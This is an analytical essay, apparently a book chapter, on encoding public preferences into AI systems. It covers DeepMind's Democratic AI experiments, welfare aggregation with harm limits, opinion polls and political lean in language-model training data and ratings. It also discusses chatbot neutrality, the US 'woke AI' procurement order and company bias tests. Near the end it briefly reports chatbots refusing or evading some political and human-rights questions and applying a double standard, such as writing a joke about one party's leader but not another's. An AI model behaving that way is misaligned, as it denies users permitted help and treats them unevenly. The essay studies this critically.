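The best-known attempt to train an AI system on votes comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) asked whether a program could find a way to share money that people would vote for.

Four people play the game over ten rounds. In each round, every player receives coins and privately decides how many to put into a common fund, keeping the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. One player, the "head", gets 10 coins a round. The other three, the "tails", each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the game.

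Koster and colleagues compared the AI's rule with three others, each of which roughly matches a political philosophy. Suppose the tails get 4 coins each and contribute all of them, while the head contributes 5 out of 10. The fund of 17 coins grows to 27.2, which the three rules divide like this:

| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Head receives | Each tail receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
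| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, players can benefit from other people's contributions without making their own, and contributions fell as the game went on. The libertarian rule removes this temptation, because everyone gets back 1.6 coins for each coin they put in, but it preserves the head's advantage. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head in this example ends the round with 8.9 coins, including the 5 they kept, but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. Heads contributed less under this rule when the other players were poorer, which left less for everyone.

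Because training a program on live players would have taken too long, Koster and colleagues used records of earlier games to train neural networks to imitate how people contribute. They gave these simulated players a formula for voting. Another network then learned by reinforcement learning to divide the fund so as to win as many simulated votes as possible. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the network's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again for money.

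| Rival | Voters | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. Koster and colleagues tested them only in games where each tail player started with 4 coins. Compared with the AI's rule, the referees were more reluctant to give the head player a low payout, and they gave tail players less credit for contributing most of their few coins.

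Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the network's rule rewards players for the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The result is impressive because the network found a popular combination that does not follow from any of the standard theories.

The AI's advantage over its strongest rival, the liberal egalitarian rule, shrank as the players' starting amounts became more unequal. The AI's rule won 64.5% of the vote when everyone started with the same amount and 54.5% under moderate inequality. In the most unequal games, where redistribution mattered most, it won 47.4%, which Koster and colleagues treat as no reliable difference between the two rules.

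### What the designers of the game chose

Koster and colleagues wanted to avoid building in researchers' own values, and they let the network set the sharing rule. But they chose the electorate, people in Britain and the United States who take paid tasks online. They gave each player one vote, whatever that player stood to gain or lose, and judged the rules by majority. They also chose the three rival rules, from a family with two adjustable parameters. Beating those three doesn't show that no other rule would beat the network's, and votes on how to divide money are especially likely to produce cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A.

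The formula for the simulated votes also matters. A simulated player votes for rule A over rule B with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(R_A − R_B)))

where R_A is the player's total payout from the fund under rule A, divided by the number of coins the player receives each round, and R_B is the same for rule B. One extra coin raises this figure by 0.5 for a player who gets 2 coins a round and by 0.1 for a player who gets 10. When the two rules are nearly tied, an extra coin therefore does about five times as much to win a poor player's vote as a rich one's. The network had this reason to favour the tails in addition to the fact that there were three of them.

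Koster and colleagues chose this formula because relative payouts predicted people's votes in pilot games better than anything else they examined, not out of sympathy for the poor. Votes in a half-hour game played for a few pounds therefore shaped what counted as a good division of wealth in the network's training. If the voters had cared about the size of the total fund, or about the worst-off player, the same method would have produced a different rule.

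In another experiment, Koster and colleagues trained a second network with simulated players who maximised their own earnings. In unequal games, that network paid mainly the three tails, who held three of the four votes, and gave little to the head. It lost to the first network's rule, which won 57.2% of the vote, because real heads soon stopped contributing and everybody became poorer. The rich player had some protection in this game because the others needed the money. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as people too ill to work, would not have this protection.

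Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, a danger known as the tyranny of the majority. They think the problem is less serious in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as laws protect minorities. Someone would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, and could not leave that decision to the same majority vote.

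Koster and colleagues also say that their results "do not imply support for a form of 'AI government'". They present the method as a way to develop policies, and elected representatives would then decide whether to carry them out. The voters in the experiment didn't know which referee was human, and Koster and colleagues think some voters might have preferred a human if they had known.

### Later experiments with votes and shared resources

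Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review this research in *Deep mechanism design* and explain why votes from real people are useful. The AI Economist learned marginal tax rates above 50% at every level of income, and as high as 80% for people on lower incomes. Few governments would consider such rates, but the simulation did not show this because it included no voters.

The review describes HCMD-zero, a successor to Democratic AI that doesn't need researchers to supply the rival rules. People play two games under a random sharing rule and vote for the one they prefer. Researchers train simulated players on the results and use them to find a rule that should win more votes. New people then play two games under that rule. After about seven cycles, the method produced a more popular rule than strong rivals devised by people.

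Taking the objective from the public removes one of the designers' choices, but Tacchetti and colleagues say that researchers still have to decide which groups to sample and which social welfare function to use when combining their preferences. They also warn that people who know their behaviour will train the system may behave strategically to influence it. They describe this kind of voting as a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and leadership.

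Other work by the group does not use votes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied a shared resource, like a fishery or a forest. Four players draw on a pool of 200 flowers. In each round a manager hands out flowers, and each player keeps some and returns the rest. Returned flowers grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200, and the game ends if it runs out. The researchers trained a network to act as manager and maximise the total that players kept over the game.

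When the manager gave everyone equal shares, the pool usually collapsed, and only 5% of games reached the 40th round. When shares were proportional to what each player had just returned, 60% of games lasted, but never with all four players still in, because anyone who returned nothing once got nothing from then on. Under the trained network, 65% of games lasted, more than half of them with all four players. Players kept about two and a half times as much in total as under the proportional rule, and their shares were more equal. When players returned nothing, the network tended to cut them off for one to five rounds and then make a generous offer to draw them back.

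The network's behaviour was hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simple rule that imitated it. If the pool contains R flowers, the manager divides a fraction (R/200)²² of them equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned. The manager therefore divides about a third of the flowers equally when the pool contains 190, and almost none of them equally when it contains 150.

In a later test, a retrained network produced a higher total but less equality than the simple rule. Players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they considered fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because the researchers explained how the simple rule worked but told players only that the network aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Someone designing a manager for a real fishery would still have to decide whether to aim for the highest total or for what people like best.

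### Treating an AI system as a voting rule

In these experiments, the public's influence ends once the rule is finished. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest examining how a finished AI system responds to what people want. They write the system as

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

where X is a request, each P is what one affected person or group has said it wants, and Y is the system's answer. For a fixed request, f takes in preferences and picks an outcome, which makes it what theorists call a social choice function. Most present AI systems ignore the P's, or have no way to receive them.

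With this description, an auditor can turn the conditions of voting theory into tests. One condition is that nobody should do worse by taking part. To test it, the auditor can run the system on many requests, with and without one group's stated preferences, and count how often the group gets a worse answer when its preferences are included. Another test compares the answer the system gives after considering everyone's preferences with the one it gives when it ignores them all. If everybody prefers the second answer, consulting people made things worse.

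These tests would be useful, because a company can easily claim to have consulted the public. But an auditor can't use them to decide which groups to include. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps school pupils find a university course. The education authorities, parents' associations and eight educational institutions state preferences, and each institution wants prominent mention. The pupils only send requests. If each group had the same influence, the institutions would have 80% of it, although they are competing for the pupils the chatbot advises.

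Bachmann and colleagues don't always recommend equal influence. They note that some people are more affected than others, and that a system could treat everyone equally by ignoring them all. They also consider proportionality, which means that a group that makes up a tenth of those concerned should be able to influence at least a tenth of the decisions. They say the counts may need to be weighted, and suggest that a council advised by experts could settle such matters democratically. That seems sensible, but it raises Baum's question about standing again, because somebody has to decide who sits on the council.

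Their paper also lists the points in a system's development at which the public could have a say, from whether to build it at all to which data and training objective to use. Before development starts, for example, people could vote on how much bias to tolerate in a program that sorts job applications. Taking the median of their proposed limits would limit the effect of a few extreme answers. The proposal is conceptual, and Bachmann and colleagues didn't test it on a real system.

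### Total welfare with a limit on harm

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses data on real people's preferences. From each person's choices between pairs of options, such as two patients who need the same kidney, a program estimates how much that person values each feature of the options. The method then describes a decision-making algorithm by its "impact", meaning how much of each feature its choices deliver, on average, compared with tossing a coin. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the value that person gives the feature. It is then fairly easy to find the algorithm with the highest total welfare, or the best one that keeps everyone above a chosen minimum.

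Suppose a food charity's algorithm decides whether to send each donation to the nearest shelter or to the poorest district. If it always chooses the poorest district instead of tossing a coin each time, that district's residents gain 3 points, the donors gain 1 and the volunteer drivers lose 2.

| Lowest welfare allowed | How often food goes to the poorest district | Residents | Donors | Drivers | Total |
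|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| −1 | 75% | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle limit halves the total. It has the same effect as giving the drivers twice the weight of the others, since at that weight their losses balance the others' gains. The strictest limit leaves the charity tossing a coin, because the drivers lose whenever the algorithm favours the poorest district. If the algorithm also made other decisions, it might compensate the drivers with, for example, better hours. Using a coin toss as the starting point for measuring harm treats the drivers as entitled to short trips half the time, and somebody who thinks hungry people have the first claim on the food would reject that.

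The paper applies the method to four sets of data, on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems (imaginary dilemmas about whom to save in an accident). On the chatbot data, from 2,387 people, maximising total welfare left some people worse off than random answers would have. A limit on harm prevented this but reduced average welfare, and stricter limits reduced it more. Most of this reduction came from protecting a small number of people.

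The results for kidneys and food are more encouraging, because people mostly differed in how strongly they held their preferences. In the trolley problems and the chatbot data, they often wanted opposite things. The paper also tests a method that makes each decision according to the preferences of one randomly chosen person, so nobody has a reason to lie about what they want. On these data, the method lost only a limited part of the possible welfare. Surveys like these can therefore show that a moral disagreement is smaller than people feared.

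But the method infers the strength of a preference from how consistently a person chooses. It gives larger numbers to someone who always picks the younger of two patients than to someone who does so 60% of the time, so the first person counts for more in the total. The second person may care just as much and find the choice harder. Adding up these numbers compares the strength of different people's preferences, which Robbins said no observation could support.

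In a survey about kidney allocation, the program measures the welfare of the people who answer, and counts them as better off when the algorithm decides as they would. A limit on harm protects them from having their views overruled too often, but it doesn't protect patients from dying on the waiting list unless those patients took part in the survey. The paper says that choices such as the weights and limits "concentrate power in whoever sets them", and leaves open who that should be.

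### Growth against the environment in opinion polls

These studies asked people about games and particular cases, such as who should get a kidney. Pollsters have asked about the larger trade-offs for decades. A government could perhaps take its weights from the public's answers.

In March 2026, 58% of Americans told Gallup that protecting the environment should come first even at the risk of curbing economic growth, while 34% put the economy first. According to Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low*, more Americans have prioritised the environment than the economy in most years since 1984. Most Democrats and independents put the environment first, while most Republicans put growth first.

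The worldwide figure is similar. Researchers at the University of Vermont combined two international surveys covering 92 countries and found that nearly 58% of people favoured the environment over growth when the two conflicted. Support was lower in Eastern Europe, Central Asia, Africa and the Middle East. In Western countries, women, younger people and those on the left were more likely to favour the environment, but the pattern was reversed in some other countries. The researchers warn that their results don't show that the public supports abandoning growth.

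Other polls give very different numbers. The Green Economy Coalition's *Global Green Attitudes Survey 2025* (2025) reports that 84% of people would choose stronger environmental protection even if it slowed growth. The coalition campaigns for such policies. GlobeScan's *Public Opinion Is Moving beyond Growth at Any Cost* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey that offered a third answer, equal priority for both goals. On average, 48% of people in 15 countries chose it, including 50% of Americans. In Gallup's poll, 92% of Americans took one side or the other, so a large part of the public seems to pick a side only when the question requires it.

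GlobeScan interprets its figures as a global shift in opinion, because only 16% chose equal priority in 2017. But it conducted the 2017 survey in person and by telephone, and the later one online. In Britain, the share choosing equal priority rose from 1% to 47%. Public opinion rarely moves that far in eight years, so the change of method probably explains much of the rise.

Opinion also changes with the economy. Gallup found that people ranked the environment below economic growth only between 2009 and 2013, after the financial crisis. Kenny (2020), in *Economic conditions and support for the prioritisation of environmental protection*, used the World Values Survey to study the same period across countries. Rising unemployment made people less likely to put the environment first, while changes in growth or national income had no such effect. The survey question mentions jobs as well as growth,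 so people may have been thinking mainly about work. An AI system that took its weights from a 2010 survey would have protected the environment less than one that used a 2005 survey. Its designer would have to decide whether people's answers during hard times reflected a better understanding of what mattered or only fear.

It isn't clear what such questions measure. *Are Environment Versus Economy Trade-Off Questions More About Environmental or Economic Attitudes* compares the standard trade-off question with one on whether environmental protection has gone far enough. Belief in climate change was much more closely related to answers to the second question. Some people who put growth first may therefore care a good deal about the environment but worry more about their income.

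### Liberty against security

Americans' answers about trading liberty for safety have also shifted. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 55% told the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, that ordinary people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Ten years later, 40% thought so. People may have had good factual reasons to change their minds, since the danger looked greater in 2001. Neither poll could give an AI system a permanent weighting of liberty against safety.

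Support also varied widely between measures. In one month of 2001, about seven in ten Americans supported a national identity card, but only about a quarter would have let the government monitor their own calls and emails. Both measures trade liberty for security, so a single weight on "liberty" would not describe what these people wanted.

Pew measured the effect of wording in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed how much data the US government was collecting on phone calls and emails. It described the surveillance programme differently to randomly chosen groups. Saying that courts had approved the programme raised support by about 12 percentage points, and mentioning terrorism raised it by about nine. Some of this is reasonable, because a programme with court approval differs from one without it. But a pollster measuring the public's view has to decide which details to mention, and that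 choice affects the result.

### Why percentages are not weights

An optimiser needs to know how much growth people would give up for a given improvement in the environment. Even a perfectly worded poll would not provide that number, because the usual question mentions no amounts. Suppose three towns, each with 100 residents, poll them on whether to protect a wetland even at some cost to incomes. The table shows the most that residents would actually pay each year.

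| Town | What residents would pay | Say yes | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58 would pay £10, 42 nothing | 58% | £10 | £5.80 |
| Second | 58 would pay £500, 42 nothing | 58% | £500 | £290 |
| Third | 10 would pay £1,000, 48 would pay £20, 42 nothing | 58% | £20 | £109.60 |

The figure is 58% in all three towns. If protecting the wetland costs £100 per resident and the majority decides, the first town should leave it unprotected and the second should protect it. In the third town, residents would pay more than £100 on average, but 90 out of 100 would vote against paying that much. Someone still has to choose between the mean and the median, as with the economists' discount rates.

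Surveys could improve on this by asking for an amount of money, but people often find it hard to give a meaningful one. In a well-known American study from 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group heard that the plan would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That works out at 4 cents per bird for each household in the first group, and about a twentieth of a cent in the third. People were probably expressing a general wish to help birds, and an optimiser that treated their answers as prices could justify almost any policy on oil ponds.

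The answer "equal priority" is no easier to use, because it doesn't specify how many tons of carbon dioxide matter as much as one point of growth. Giving both goals a weight of 1 would make the result depend on the units. Most people who choose this answer probably mean that politicians should look for policies that serve both goals. That is useful guidance in a search for new options, but it doesn't help if the goals still conflict after the search.

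Asking people to choose between detailed packages avoids some of these problems. A survey can offer a choice between a town with 2% more income and no wetland and one with the wetland and present incomes, then vary the amounts until people change their minds. Researchers do roughly this with kidney patients. The method can produce exchange rates for the people who answer, which are much better evidence than a one-line poll. The town would still have to decide how to handle residents whose rates differ, and whether the survey should have included people downstream.

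### Whether people want an AI to decide

People could also authorise an AI system to make the trade-offs instead of deciding each one themselves. Most people were unwilling to do this in the Collective Intelligence Project's research and in the American polls on AI in government, but the answers depend heavily on the question asked.

A 2021 survey by IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of people in Britain and 60% in the United States were opposed. Because the question also proposed having fewer politicians, respondents may have been thinking more about their politicians than about algorithms.

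These figures describe attitudes to an algorithm whose objective nobody had specified. A Spaniard who wants an honest vote on the budget and one who wants lower taxes could both support giving an algorithm a seat in parliament, each expecting it to vote the way they want. Once it voted on a budget, at least one of them would find out that it had a different objective.

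## Language models and the politics of training data

An algorithm with a seat in parliament would need an objective before it could vote on a budget. If it were a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, probably nobody would have written that objective as a formula. A language model learns from text in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web. In post-training, it learns to behave as an assistant from a much smaller set of example answers and judgements of answers. If it then recommends Ecology over Growth, the weight it gives each comes largely from its training data.

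People make choices about a language model's training data, just as an official does when setting a discount rate. They decide what to record, which records to keep, how to label them, and whose ratings should shape the finished model. These choices can be easy to overlook because a huge collection of web pages seems only to record what people have written.

### From the record to the label

Rehak's example of predictive policing concerns what the police record and use. In it, adding the value of the damage moves the forecast hot spots to the financial districts. Suppose a market district has 200 bicycle thefts a year at £300 each, and a banking district has five frauds at £2 million each. The market district is 40 times worse by number of crimes, but the banking district is more than 160 times worse by money lost. If the police never recorded losses, neither they nor a program trained on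 their files could compare the districts by money lost.

Rehak finds the same kind of choice in a ride-hailing app. Its designers record the car, the price and the driver's rating, but probably not whether the driver is happy, which a trade union would want to know, or what tyres the car has, which would interest a repair shop. With language models, much of this selection happens before developers get involved, because some people write much more online than others.

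Developers then decide what to keep. They usually remove duplicates, spam and low-quality pages, which requires a standard of quality. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) describe this process for OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its data, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* A broad collection of web pages accounted for 90% of the computation in pre-training, and a smaller, more heavily filtered collection accounted for the last 10%.

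Labelling data involves further judgements. Ceron and colleagues had two people read 200 documents and mark whether each supported, opposed or was neutral on eight political positions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two scored 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on restrictive financial policy, although they followed the same written guidelines. Even a label that everyone accepts can cause problems, as in Rehak's example of a program that grants credit on the basis of income. The program carries the pay gap over into lending if it uses women's actual incomes, but correcting for the gap means departing from those figures.

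### Counting political documents

Companies rarely publish the data behind commercial chatbots, so Ceron and colleagues studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose training data is open and doesn't overlap. They drew random samples from five collections and used all of a sixth. After removing non-English text, they had about 1.4 million documents. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of the two decided when they disagreed.

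| Collection | Stage | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo) | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo) | Late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon) | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (OLMo) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
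| Preferred answers (OLMo) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4% of the documents in the pre-training collections lean left or right, compared with 2.46% in the post-training sets. Ceron and colleagues report an average of 3.16 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. This average gives all six collections equal weight, although Dolma 3 is more than a thousand times the size of the set of example answers. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents averages about 2.1 in the four pre-training collections and about 5.4 in the two post-training sets.

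The true imbalance may be larger. In a test on news articles labelled by people, the classifier recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, often mistaking the rest for neutral. Ceron and colleagues also counted articles in three of the collections by the known politics of their news outlets, without using the classifier, and again found more from the left.

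They then compared the documents with the models' own opinions. They took 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries find a suitable party, such as a proposal for free childcare at least three days a week. They put each statement to the models in six wordings, with 12 different instructions, 30 times each, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The answers gave each model a score between −1 and 1 on eight issues. Another language model judged which documents supported or opposed the same positions, and each collection received the score

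(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean they lay exactly on a straight line. Both the models and the documents mostly favoured a larger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economics and restrictions on migration. Both generally took only a weak position on law and order.

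Ceron and colleagues warn that a correlation doesn't establish a cause. Another reason for caution is that the pre-training collections are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their scores. If a model's opinions have a correlation of 0.9 with its own data, and those data have a correlation of 0.96 with another model's, then its opinions must have a correlation of at least 0.74 with data it wasn't trained on. To show that the documents cause the opinions, researchers would have to change the documents, retrain the model and see whether its answers changed.

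The results for OLMo 3 help show where its political lean came from, because the model already favoured the same side on each issue before post-training. The example answers took significantly stronger positions than the pre-training documents on five of the eight issues, but they didn't reverse any. A company that dislikes its chatbot's politics therefore can't assume that they came from the people who rated its answers.

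### Where the centre is

One remedy is to remove left-leaning documents or add right-leaning ones until the numbers match, but this requires somebody to decide first where the centre is. Suppose a training set has 100 documents about rents: 40 in favour of a freeze, 40 in favour of capping increases at inflation, and 20 against any controls.

| How the developer classes the inflation limit | Left | Right | To balance the collection |
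|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 40 | 20 | Remove 20 documents that want a freeze |
| Left | 80 | 20 | Remove 60 documents that want controls |
| Right | 40 | 60 | Remove 20 documents that oppose a freeze |

Each collection would be balanced by its developer's own definition but would give a model a different picture of the rent debate. A rent limit tied to inflation might sound radical in Texas and like a compromise in Berlin. A survey could find the middle of public opinion, but only for a country and year that the developer had picked. The developer would need agreement on the centre before the data could supply it, which is the same circularity that Rehak finds in apolitical optimisation.

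A balanced collection would also consist mostly of documents on neither side. Ceron and colleagues put centrist and non-political texts together in the neutral group because even experts struggle to separate them. A description of a country's tax system can seem informative until it dwells a little on the system's inefficiencies. They checked the neutral documents and found that most had no political subject, but such texts can still contain a judgement about what matters. A business report that welcomes a rise in GDP, for example, assumes that growth is good, and thousands of such reports might influence a model more than a few essays arguing for growth.

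On some questions, training data should not give opposing views equal space. Nobody should want a chatbot trained on as many defences of slavery as arguments against it. Ceron and colleagues observe that giving every opinion the same room could extend to apologies for Nazism, and they ask developers to document what is in the data rather than balance it equally. This is sensible because people who know which way a model leans can allow for it, but a developer who documented everything would still have to decide which way the model should lean.

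### Ratings as votes

Human ratings might seem more democratic than web pages. In a common form of post-training, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer assumes that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

which has the same form as the formula for simulated votes in DeepMind's experiment. The developer finds the scores that best fit the raters' choices, then trains the model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, this training multiplies the odds of giving answer 1 rather than answer 2 by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty.

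Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that favours growth and 40% prefer one that favours ecology. The difference between the scores is then about 0.41. If β is 0.1, a common value, a model that gave each answer half the time before training will favour growth 98% of the time afterwards, so the minority has almost no influence on the result. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of majority bias among the drawbacks of letting human ratings settle how a model handles political questions.

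Suppose groups A, B and C in the town with three policies supply equal numbers of raters, who compare answers recommending Growth, Ecology and Liberty, with each pair coming up equally often. Each policy beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by two to one, so the best-fitting scores are all equal. Training on these scores doesn't favour any policy, so the model keeps recommending whichever one its pre-training favoured. If the company instead hires twice as many raters from A as from each of the other groups, Growth gets the highest score, as it would under a Borda count. Recruiting people who are available on weekday mornings could produce such an imbalance by accident, and so change the policy that the chatbot recommends to everybody.

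### Three senses of neutrality

Disputes over biased chatbots often involve different ideas of what "unbiased" means. In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) borrow John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. For a chatbot, neutrality of procedure would mean following the same rules for every party. Neutrality of aim would mean that the developer doesn't intend to help any party. Neutrality of effect would mean that no party gains or loses support because people use the chatbot.

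Treating political parties neutrally can conflict with having a neutral effect on them. Suppose a chatbot answers every question about a party's record in office with official figures. It follows the same rule for all parties, and its developer may have no favourite, but the party with the worse record will probably lose votes. To prevent that, the chatbot would have to be less frank about one party than about the other. Dai and Xiao report that Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible and that people should stop trying to achieve it.

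Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality is impossible in every form. A moderate answer is also a political position, and staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even a commitment to neutrality expresses values, such as tolerance. Nobody could confirm that a system was neutral, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its designers' intentions are hard to know. Language models' answers also vary at random, so a model that was neutral on average could still be biased in a particular conversation.

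This argument is persuasive for contested questions, but a chatbot that tells a voter where the polling station is doesn't take a political side in any way that matters. Fisher and colleagues agree that questions like this need a plain answer, and they propose eight ways to approximate neutrality on the rest.

| Applies to | Approximation | What the system does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
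| One answer | Refusal | Declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| One answer | Avoidance | Gives related facts without answering | The choice of facts may hint at a view |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable views | Somebody must define "reasonable" |
| One answer | Output transparency | Answers, and labels the answer as biased | The answer may still sway the user |
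| One system | Uniform neutrality | Treats all users and similar topics alike | It can't adapt to the user's needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Mirrors the user's own politics | It reinforces what the user already thinks |
| One system | System transparency | Comes with an account of its biases | People who know of a bias can still be swayed by it |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Competes with systems that have other biases | Some views lack the money to build a system |

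Each of these approaches is neutral in some respects but not others. For example, a chatbot that avoids saying how much of a budget should go to schools might mention that schools now get 30%, which some readers will take as approval of 30%. Uniform neutrality requires a system to ignore who is asking, while reflective neutrality requires it to find out, so a designer has to choose between them. People who want to hear both sides will choose differently from people who want an assistant that shares their outlook.

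Fisher and colleagues asked four models then in use for opinions on political topics. OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without acknowledging it in 20.8% of its answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 8.1%. GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and a human check of a sample found 75% agreement with its classifications.

Fisher and colleagues wanted a direct answer to questions about universal human rights, so it counted against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. The questions came from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Most people would agree that a chatbot shouldn't present slavery as a matter of opinion, but the declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, which many free-market economists would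 dispute. The researchers call their choice of desired answers subjective. Anyone who repeats the test will have to decide which questions are settled, and this decision can change which model looks neutral.

### The American order against "woke AI"

Governments have begun to make this decision for the models they buy. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This last exception is close to what Fisher and colleagues call transparency.

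The order was partly a response to real errors. One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when asked for pictures of them. People of any party could object to that inaccuracy. But the order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a set of policies meant to help groups that have faced discrimination, an ideological dogma. Its description of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study with data and disagree about. A model that accurately summarised research finding systemic racism might satisfy the first principle and still face a complaint under the second. The order gives no example of a dogma from the right, though a later president could issue the same text with a different example.

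The guidance that followed was much less combative. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restated the second principle without the words "such as DEI". As Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) pointed out, "woke" appears in the guidance only in the title of the order, and the rest of the guidance reads like rules for high-risk contracts. Vendors must provide their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, materials for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also choose to request the results of a vendor's own bias tests.

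Vought's guidance recognises that neutrality matters more for some purposes than for others. Its example is a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality. This case resembles Rehak's factory, where people already agree on the goal and the method. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their procedures, and the Department of Energy published *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) in May. The guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the White House extends it.

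The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many federal agencies, drafted a standard contract clause that referred to "unbiased AI principles". Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The version described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and may suspend its use at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the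 law firm Wiley.

A day later, the Pentagon sent its buyers a memo that relies on the original principles. The memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory and supplies template language for contracts (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company could therefore sell the same chatbot to two parts of the government in the same month under noticeably different definitions of an unbiased model. The GSA's clause also lets officials decide what counts as ideological content. Setting such terms is a political choice, even though an elected government may have every right to set them for its own purchases.

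### What bias tests can achieve

AI companies also run their own tests for political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI described one that uses about 500 questions on 100 topics to check for five kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own and covering only one side. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most of those answers are not about politics, so the share among political answers must be higher.

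Anthropic published a different test a month later. It used 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, and an Anthropic model graded whether the two answers were equally good. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also measured how often models acknowledged opposing views, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 46%. Companies have an interest in passing tests they write, but Anthropic released the questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the work.

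Paired tests are valuable because they can reveal a double standard without anyone having to decide where the political centre is. If a chatbot writes a joke about one party's leader and refuses to write one about the other's, supporters of both parties can see the difference. The company can correct it by having the chatbot write both jokes or neither. This is a little like using the Pareto test to find waste, because people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that something is wrong.

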